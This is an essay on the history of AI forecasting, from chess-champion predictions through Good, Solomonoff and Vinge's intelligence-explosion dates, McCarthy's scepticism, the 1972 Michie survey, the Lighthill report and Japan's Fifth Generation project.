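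Inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, according to the *kurzweil-1990* entry in AGIRecord, an online collection of AI predictions. He later explained that programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating hardly moved. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted ratings from 1965 onwards in their 1995 textbook and correctly predicted 1997, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). Their forecast was only two years ahead, and IBM was already building Deep Blue when they made it.

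| Forecaster | Year made | Method | Predicted year | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Judgement | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy | 1986 | Rating trend | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 43 experts and players (median) | 1989 | Judgement | About 2000 | About 3 years late |
| Levy | 1989 | Judgement | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Machine speed | 1992 at the earliest | 5 years early |
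| Kurzweil | 1990 | Rating trend | By 1998 | None |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |
| Russell and Norvig | 1995 | Rating trend | 1997 | None |

The forecasts extrapolated from ratings were all within three years of the correct date, while individual judgements were often far off. But the median of the 1989 guesses did as well as Levy's graph, so the case for extrapolation is stronger against one person's judgement, even an expert's, than against the median of many guesses.

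Some of the error also depends on what counts as beating the champion. One participant in the 1993 discussion guessed 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, so he was right about the game, but his guess for the match was 23 years too late. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that even the match win did not fulfil Simon's prediction, because IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds. If the test is an ordinary computer with a higher rating than any person, the right year is 2006, and the experts' mean of 2005 was only one year early.

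### What a chess champion was supposed to prove

Some researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior", as Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck put it in a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes. The researchers assumed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find them in chess as easily as anywhere and then use them elsewhere. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought this should have looked doubtful at the time, since many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

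The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. A program without general intelligence beat the world champion in 1997, so a forecast of a chess champion was not also a forecast of human-level AI.

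By then, Levy treated whether a computer could win at chess and whether it could think as separate questions. He told Omni magazine that he was "absolutely sure" a computer would become a formidable world champion, but he also said that a chess program "isn't thinking", only carrying out instructions (Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*).

Deep Blue won mainly by calculation. A chess program of its kind lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. When it has searched as far ahead as time allows, it scores each final position based on the pieces left and features such as king safety. It then works backwards from these scores to find the best first move, assuming that each side always plays its best move.

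Each further half-move would multiply the work by about 38, but programmers cut this to about six with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. If the program has already found a safe move and then finds that another would lose its queen to one of the replies, it can reject that second move without checking the other replies.

The combinatorial explosion persisted despite pruning, but searching a few half-moves deeper raised a chess program's rating by hundreds of points, and faster machines let programmers keep adding depth. Moravec (1998) estimates in *Power and Presence* that the number of move sequences a machine could explore rose ten-million-fold in forty years. With pruning, that increase adds about nine half-moves of depth, or 1,800 points at the earlier rate of 200 points per half-move. This is close to the full rise in ratings, from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. The calculation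 is rough, because the gains shrank near the top and programmers also improved the scoring of positions, but it explains most of the rise without any general theory of thought.

Chess also got unusually good hardware. IBM wanted the publicity, and Hsu designed chips that could only play chess. By Moravec's estimate, they calculated moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at three million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while most AI research before 1990 used computers running at about one MIPS.

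Hofstadter conceded the point after Deep Blue's first win against Kasparov in 1996. He told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. People do think when they play chess, but a machine could win by a different method. Researchers could therefore learn little from its victory about how people think, and nothing about when a machine would match them at other work.

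### Go

In the years after the Dartmouth workshop, Arthur Samuel of IBM predicted that computers would beat the world champions at checkers, chess and Go by 1984. He was 13 years early for chess and 32 for Go. The methods that worked for chess failed at Go because a player has about 250 possible moves in an average position, and counting stones reveals little about who is winning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take about ten more years, and *The New Chess World Champion* (December 2014) still gave people "some breathing room at Go".

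In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It combined search with neural networks that learned from human games and from games against itself to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Hut had reasonably doubted that faster chess-style search would be enough, but he had no way to predict when a better method would appear. Neither AlphaGo nor Deep Blue could do office work, but AlphaGo's method applied more widely. Its successor AlphaZero used the same learning procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

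### Why the method is hard to reuse

Levy could project a date because he had a record of machines' past ratings and the champion's rating on the same scale. He didn't need to know which improvements would keep the machines' ratings rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable measure of progress towards human-level AI. They suggest that this may be why most earlier forecasts of it did worse than the chess forecasts.

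When machines and people both take a test, a forecaster can extrapolate the machines' scores to estimate when they will match people, but the estimate applies only to that test. The trend in chess ratings predicted very accurately when a machine would become chess champion. Anyone who shared Hofstadter's view would have treated the same trend as a forecast of general intelligence, and would have been badly wrong.

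Computer speed is easier to measure over many decades, and forecasters can extend that trend too. But they have to guess how much speed human-level AI would need, whereas Hsu's team could look up the chess rating of Kasparov, the player they were trying to beat.

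## Dates for an intelligence explosion, from Good to Vinge

Some forecasters were more interested in what would happen after machines matched people than in when that would happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did it as well as people could help to build a better one, which could then build its own successor. This rapid, self-reinforcing growth in machine intelligence is called an intelligence explosion.

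An intelligence explosion is a process that may or may not begin once machines reach human-level ability. Human-level machines might find each improvement harder than the last and progress no faster than human engineers do. An explosion might also start before any machine reached human level, if one was brilliant at designing chips and programs but could do little else.

A dated forecast of an intelligence explosion combines the date of the first machine good enough to start it with the delay between that machine and the explosion. Two people might both expect an explosion in 2030, one because the machine would arrive in 2000 and improve slowly for thirty years, the other because it would arrive in 2029 and improve within months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the date and the delay as separate questions in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* Earlier forecasters mostly put a date on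 the machine and said only that the delay would be short.

### Good's dates from 1959 to 1970

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes in the Second World War. In a lecture published by IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if someone built such a brain within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He argued that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to work on designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur.

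Good gave three more forecasts over the next eleven years. Muehlhauser collected them.

| Year made | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by the end of 2000 | Up to 35 |
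| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 |

Good changed his mind less than the table suggests. He finished the first draft of the 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in April 1963, only months after guessing 1978. A best guess of 1978 is consistent with thinking it only "more probable than not" that the machine will arrive by 2000. His central date was about 1979 in the first forecast and 1978 in the second. The one clear revision came in 1970, when he moved the date to 1994, about fifteen years later than the one he had given eleven years before.

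Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nobody had built one by 2004, and nobody has yet, since the best models still do worse than ordinary employees on Epoch's office tasks. Two of the last three forecasts were therefore wrong, and the 1965 one gave better-than-even odds to something that didn't happen. The first forecast was conditional, and it can't come true. If the first really useful artificial brain arrives between 1989 and 2059, Good was too early, and if none arrives by 2059, the condition isn't met.

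Good predicted the method much better than the date. In 1965 most AI researchers were writing rules by hand, but he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network. It would learn the meaning of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. He also thought the machine would need great skill with ordinary language. Today's language models fit this description quite well, though he imagined connecting the network with tiny radio transmitters.

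Good gave two reasons for expecting the delay to be short. One, from 1959, was that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued work on ordinary computers partly because it might lengthen this period and give people a chance to adapt. This argument now looks weak, because AI has been useful for years without coming close to a critical size.

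Good's second reason was about cost. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could "fairly probably" build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He gave no calculation for this estimate, and the price of the better machine doesn't show how many years it would take to design.

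### From a lizard to Newton

Good's 1962 argument, which Muehlhauser quotes, explains why he thought the whole task might take only sixteen years. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. So, Good reasoned, the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts. This assumes that the longer evolution took to produce an ability, the harder engineers will find it to reproduce. But most of that time may have gone into things a machine doesn't need, such as digestion, and the most difficult developments may have come in the last million years.

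Good thought that a lizard's handicap was its small brain, and that engineers who had built an artificial lizard could next build an artificial baby at "many times the expense". This assumes that a baby's brain is mostly a larger version of the same design. The success of larger neural networks gives the assumption some support, although language models were not developed by first simulating a simpler animal's brain and then enlarging it.

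A further small percentage increase in cost would then produce "the baby Newton and better". People's brains are similar in size and structure, so a brain like Newton's would plausibly cost little more to build than anyone else's. But the claim also assumes that what made Newton exceptional was in his brain at birth, and that engineers would know which small change to make.

Finally, people would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. A human Newton takes about twenty years to educate, which is longer than Good allowed for the entire programme, so the machine would have to learn much faster than a child. One Newton might also not be enough. Computers improve through the work of thousands of people, and adding one brilliant researcher would speed up that work only a little, unless the machine were very fast or its owners could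 make many copies.

Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen by 1978 at a cost of 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or between $50 million and $5 billion. No step in his argument includes a length of time, so the argument supports the order of events much better than the date.

### Solomonoff's growth equations

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, tried to calculate the delay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a series of milestones after Dartmouth itself:

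| Milestone | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
| A machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and one that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years later |
| Problem solving near human level in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years later |
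| Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years later |
| Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years later |

If "a few years" means three, Solomonoff's likelier figures put near-human problem solving between 1995 and 2023. He considered the general theory the main bottleneck. He allowed that expert systems might produce something superficially like human-level problem solving without one, but he doubted they would go far. Researchers have since built language models, which can read almost any English text, without such a theory.

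The eleven years at the end of the table come from two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community at the start equal to 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machines. At *R* = 1 and the starting price, a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Then:

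d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. By the second, the price of computing falls in proportion to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733 so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years, as he thought it was doing in 1985. A community twice as large would halve it in two. Together the equations give:

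d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*

The growth rate eventually rises with the square of *c*, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate is proportional to *c* and every doubling takes the same time. With *R* = 0.1, the first doubling takes 5.3 years, the next 2.8, then 1.4, then 0.7. Because the times keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit into about 11 years, at which point *c* reaches infinity. Solomonoff found that cutting spending to a tenth of that level, *R* = 0.01, only delays this point to 21.5 years.

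To get a calendar date, he guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1. With 2025 as the starting point, the infinity falls in about 2036.

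Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have stopped being valid, but he still thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those eleven years "very likely". This forecast is less cautious than it sounds, because it requires his equations to hold almost up to the point where he expected them to fail. In those equations, *c* is still only about 12 a year before the infinity and passes 100 about six weeks before it.

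In an afterthought to the paper, he admitted that his estimated price for hardware equivalent to a brain might be three to ten times too low, which alone would delay the date by six to thirteen years. He thought another error might cancel this one, because a single large machine would do better research than the same hardware divided among many separate minds.

### Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made the best-known forecast of this kind at a NASA symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes our existing models of the future useless. Vinge described four ways of reaching that point: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users,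 people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If four routes were independent and each had a 30% chance of working, there would be a 76% chance that at least one worked. But Vinge wrote that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and he later added that the fourth did too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would be set back at once, so having four routes adds less confidence than it would if they were independent.

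Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement in hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's processing power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Yet his range ends two years before the latest date for hardware parity, which would leave no time for false starts if parity came that late.

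Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, by 2023. Because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, he then gave a more specific range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The first prediction failed. The second was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and as of December 2026 its range has four years left.

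Vinge kept the same dates as they approached. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still thought the range reasonable, and in a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, he repeated it, barring catastrophes. The end of the range was 37 years away when he first gave it and 20 years away in 2010. Others have preferred different dates. Kurzweil, for example, expects a singularity by 2045.

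Unless a machine is better than people at everything by 2030, people may still disagree then about whether Vinge was right, because one of his routes to superhuman intelligence, linking people with computers, is loosely defined. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts as superhuman intelligence, it existed before his range began. Otherwise, it is hard to say how close the link between person and computer has to be, and whether a mathematician who proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude would qualify.

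Vinge was far less definite about how soon superhuman machines would follow human-level ones. In 1993 he expected them "shortly" afterwards. By 2003 he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which would take a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. In a 2008 essay excerpted by Gizmodo, he supported the hard takeoff by citing fast-spreading computer worms and the rise of humans among the animals. But a worm copies itself without becoming more intelligent, and the rise of humans, though fast for evolution, took far longer than a few hundred hours.

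### Whether the returns diminish

The main objection to all three forecasters is that self-improvement may get harder as it goes on, because the easy improvements come first and a machine twice as capable may face problems more than twice as difficult. Vinge thought the strongest argument against a singularity was a version of this objection, that people might have enough hardware but be unable to organise it. He proposed a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a thousandfold increase adds only about ten times that amount. *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* includes a proposal to add a "resistive term", because power supplies fail, nothing works perfectly, and even a superhuman mind has to deal with the laws of physics.

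Solomonoff assumed that every halving of the price of computing needs the same amount of research. If each halving instead needs twice as much as the one before, the infinity in his equations disappears and growth becomes roughly exponential. The community then doubles about every five years, and a hundredfold increase takes 36 years instead of 11. If the difficulty rises more slowly than that, there is still an infinity, but it comes later. In his equations, then, rising difficulty prevents a runaway only if the research needed at least doubles with each halving of the price.

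Solomonoff's afterthought about large machines provides a reply. Human researchers can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one machine could share everything. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the processing power to produce much more than *n* times as much science. If doubling its size quadrupled its output, for example, the infinity would disappear only if each halving of the price needed at least four times as much research as the last. But this was a conjecture about machines nobody had built, and large organisations often gain less and less from adding people.

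The only experiments Solomonoff could cite were discouraging. Newell and Simon had failed to get the General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had found useful rules of thumb in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good ones for itself, although he remained optimistic. Both programs were so far below human level that their failures are little evidence of what a human-level machine could do. But they suggest that people would have to do most of the improving until such a machine existed, so an explosion could not come before then, and Good's forecast of when that would be had already proved wrong.

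## Why researchers stopped giving dates after 1970

In the 1970s AI researchers almost stopped publishing dates for human-level AI. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in a collection of individual forecasts. Two were by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated from computer power. The collection missed some forecasts, including Solomonoff's 1985 timetable and several others that Muehlhauser came across. Even so, three is very few for a field whose founders had often given dates.

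Researchers probably stopped giving dates partly out of embarrassment, since Simon's deadlines had started to pass. But John McCarthy had also come to think that nobody was in a position to give a date, and he had an argument for it.

### McCarthy's case against dates

In May 1973 McCarthy wrote a memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, for a meeting about government support. He still expected machines to do every intellectual task that people can do, because he regarded intelligence as a mechanism and thought people could understand and program any mechanism. But he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme with "a substantial probability of producing high intelligence in a specific time". He compared the difficulty to using DNA to design an artificial animal that would have chosen properties and breed true.

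His position amounts to this:

1. Human-level AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. More money, people and computers improve what researchers can already do, but nobody knows how much of them it takes to produce a new idea.
3. So neither past effort nor planned effort tells us when human-level AI will arrive.

A puzzle that McCarthy discussed in a 1964 memo illustrates the second premise. Two squares at opposite corners of a chessboard are removed, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program that tries one arrangement after another makes no progress, and it does even worse on a larger board. The task is impossible on any board with an even number of squares per side, because the two missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white. A faster computer would speed up the search but would not help anyone notice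 the colours. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, used the puzzle to show how the right piece of knowledge can replace a hopeless search, and added that nobody had yet written a program that could invent such ways of looking at a problem.

McCarthy did give dates for work that needed no new ideas. In written answers for an interview, *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), he expected programs that sort cases into categories to become economically important in five to ten years. He doubted that household robots would arrive within fifty years.

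The first premise is weak because researchers can be wrong about which problems need a new idea. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy said that master-level chess would probably have to wait until programmers could easily and flexibly give a program general patterns of play, and that he didn't see how to set a date for that. But Belle reached master level in 1983, mostly through fast search. The second premise is also open to doubt. If more researchers or cheaper experiments make new ideas more frequent, then the amount of effort is some evidence of when those ideas will arrive, though not enough to name a year.

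### What "five to 500 years" means

McCarthy gave reporters a shorter version of this argument. In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser found, he said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take five to 500 years. The point of the joke was that a huge engineering effort is useful only after somebody has worked out what to build. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different version of the quotation, dated 1978, which adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.

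Taken literally, McCarthy's range runs from 1982 to 2477. Human-level AI did not arrive before 1982, so nobody now alive will see the prediction proved wrong. The range does contradict both people who promised a machine in three years and people who thought one impossible. But it doesn't specify how likely the dates in between are, which a government deciding what to fund in 1977 would have wanted to know. If every year in the range is equally likely, the chance of human-level AI by 1997 was 3%, and the halfway point falls around 2229. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, the chance by 1997 was 30%, and the halfway point is 2027.

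The width of the range is easier to defend. If human-level AI needs one idea, and that idea has a 1.4% chance of being discovered in any given year, there is an even chance that it will be discovered within about fifty years. Even a forecaster who knew the 1.4% figure exactly would need a range of 4 to 210 years to have a 90% chance of being right. McCarthy didn't know the figure, so he had good reason to give a wider range.

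The same assumption helps explain why he could repeat "between 5 and 500 years" in 1987, ten years after he first said it. If the chance of success is the same every year, a decade without success does not change the expected wait. Strictly, he should have lengthened the range a little, because that decade was some evidence that the yearly chance is low.

### The 1972 survey

Other researchers gave dates when asked. Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Michie published the results as a graph. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post Stuart wrote on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, lists the counts, which add up to 63 answers.

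| Answer | Date implied | Number of experts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 1992 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 26 | 41% |

The median answer is 50 years, which points to 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this is a longer wait than in almost all later surveys, where the median was 30 to 40 years. She also points out that the options were coarse. Somebody who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50, so the real median could be earlier.

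The 17 experts who chose twenty years or less were clearly wrong. The 20 who chose fifty were also wrong if they meant "by 2022", because no machine in 2022 could do anything close to the full range of intellectual work. The other 26 were right, but they chose "more than 50 years", which covers every later date. Only a quarter of the experts picked twenty years, which counts against the claim that AI researchers have always said "twenty years".

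The poll's respondents don't seem to have had a chance to state their confidence, as Muehlhauser notes, so we can't tell a firm estimate of "50 years" from a guess. The results have no separate category for "never". Michie's article doesn't define "adult human level" and barely describes the method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Michie wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that people could only record samples of opinion for now.

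Respondents also rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half thought it negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

Sotala finds the poll interesting because its respondents were more pessimistic than the people who had published predictions of their own accord. We would expect this gap if optimists are more eager to publish. But the poll was taken in 1972, a time of disappointment, and the gap could reflect that mood as much as the way the respondents were chosen. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

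Some scientists still made bold forecasts that year. "Able and respected scientists" wrote privately to the mathematician James Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

### What had gone wrong

Machine translation was the first big disappointment. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

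An example from Terry Winograd, which Michie repeats, shows why the problem was much harder than it looked. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilmen. If the ending is "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. A program translating the sentence into French has to choose between *ils* and *elles*, and grammar and a dictionary aren't enough to decide. The program needs some knowledge of councils and demonstrations, and the next sentence may require knowledge of something else.

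Researchers learned a similar lesson from robots. Michie remarked that people think walking about and handling objects are simple because a lifetime of practice has made everyone a grandmaster at them. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon could use a few equations and the routines that programmers had written for every likely situation. Going to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked.

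Lighthill tried to find a general explanation for the disappointments. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, to survey the field, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with replies from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He approved of research on automating particular jobs and of computer models of the brain. He criticized the work in between, on robots and general problem-solving, which was supposed to join the two into one science.

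Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, which he argued gets worse as a program's store of knowledge grows. Programs worked only when programmers had supplied detailed knowledge of one subject to narrow the search. The best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. One ether with twenty carbon atoms has 11,428,365 candidate structures. DENDRAL's chemical rules and one kind of measurement reduced them to 22,366, and a second measurement left only one. But those rules were useful only in chemistry. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

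McCarthy replied in his review that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, objected that the work Lighthill disliked was basic research into how intelligence is possible, with aims of its own. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that general programs were close. McCarthy even agreed with Lighthill about the predictions. He blamed them on people who had invented a general scheme, such as the General Problem Solver, and believed that any problem would fit into it. He wished they would express their hopes more guardedly.

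Lighthill's own forecast did well. He reported that people who had studied this work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about later periods. His argument was a weaker reason to think such systems would stay out of reach, because he didn't foresee that large neural networks would learn most of their knowledge from text.

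Lighthill's report can't have caused the caution in Michie's survey, since it came out the year after the poll. Lighthill described most researchers as already disappointed when he talked to them.

### Whether there was a first AI winter

In the usual account, funding then collapsed. In Britain, the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, according to one of the histories Muehlhauser read. In the United States, Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

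The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that these cuts amounted to an AI winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that the council commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, and that Congress acted out of Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities. Meanwhile the field grew, with membership of the main American association for AI researchers rising from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh thinks the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories most, and that people from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs of the period. He places the real winter, a two-decade slump, after the collapse of expert systems.

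Other writers disagree about the dates. Muehlhauser notes that Russell and Norvig begin the "dose of reality" in 1966, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". They disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Membership figures measure interest in AI, and many members may have had no hope of seeing human-level AI in their lifetimes.

Haigh's figures make it harder to blame the missing dates on a lack of money. Scarce funding can also encourage bolder claims. Patrick Winston, who led MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

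A simpler explanation is that many researchers had turned to other goals. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) described machines as "still remote" from human thought and asked AI experts for dates for particular products instead. Expert systems then gave researchers something useful to build. McCarthy, in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, complained that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that left human-level AI out.

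### The 1984 warning

By 1984 companies were investing heavily in expert systems, and older researchers were nervous. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel by describing a worst case. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed his description in full. In this scenario, within five years the American and Japanese government programmes would fail, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people, he said, called this the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", so the phrase was already in use when the panel made it public. The article *AI winter* credits the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, but Minsky wasn't one of the five panellists McDermott introduced.

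Drew McDermott thought his scenario unlikely, and the panelists disagreed about how worried to be. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that customers would abandon AI just because it was less wonderful than they had hoped. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk" at worst. He also recalled that only five years earlier, people in AI had been talking about cloning the human mind. This suggests that researchers kept making bold claims in conversation after they had stopped publishing them.

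Schank, also of Yale, was the only panellist to mention a failed prediction of his own. Ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much, Schank replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. He told the audience that he hadn't done it, and that he now wasn't sure fifty would be enough.

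## The government computing programmes of the 1980s

Researchers had become reluctant to give dates for human-level AI, but in the 1980s governments paid many of them to build more limited machines by set deadlines. Japan announced a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers in 1981. Britain and the United States soon started their own programmes, partly because they feared Japan would overtake them. None of these programmes produced human-level AI, but that alone does not make them failed predictions, because their deadlines were for more limited machines.

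But a programme target differs from a forecast, which gives a date that the forecaster expects to be right. Officials may set a target to win money, to make researchers hurry, or to get several teams to finish together, and a hard target can serve these purposes even if the teams will probably miss it. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the American programme, suggests that perhaps 85% of projects failed at the programme's sponsor, DARPA (formerly ARPA), because the agency looked for risky projects with large payoffs. Officials who expect most of their projects to fail can't believe all of their own deadlines. Missing such a deadline shows that the work was hard, but not necessarily that anyone had misjudged it.

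### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation Computer Project from 1982 to 1992. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro described the project's goals in 1982 and reread his description ten years later for the final evaluation. According to Shapiro (1992), the ultimate goal was to build hardware and software for "the major computer applications of the next decade", which the Japanese expected to involve processing knowledge. They also hoped to raise Japan's prestige and answer the accusation that it only exploited foreign ideas. Early plans mentioned machines that would translate and hold conversations, but the goal Shapiro recorded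 was a new kind of computer, not a machine that could do all the intellectual work people do.

The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of instructions. One rule might be that a pump needs servicing if it is overheating and its oil is old. When a user asks which pumps need servicing, the computer works backwards from the question, finding the overheating pumps and checking the oil in each. Many processors can share this work, each checking different pumps. Applying a rule once counts roughly as one logical inference. The planners wanted between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second. Roland and Shiman report a DARPA estimate that logic machines at the time performed about 10,000 per second.

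Speed of this kind doesn't make a machine intelligent. It helps little against the combinatorial explosion, and a machine that reasons quickly from rules about heat and oil will still miss a pump installed backwards.

The engineers came fairly close to their hardware target. They first spoke of 1,000 processors working in parallel, and by October 1989 the number had fallen to 64, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). But the largest of the final machines had 512, and the project reached the lower part of its planned range of speeds. The project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* calls the result "the fastest symbol processing machine". The planners had also left themselves room to adjust, because they planned each of the three stages in detail only at the end of the previous one.

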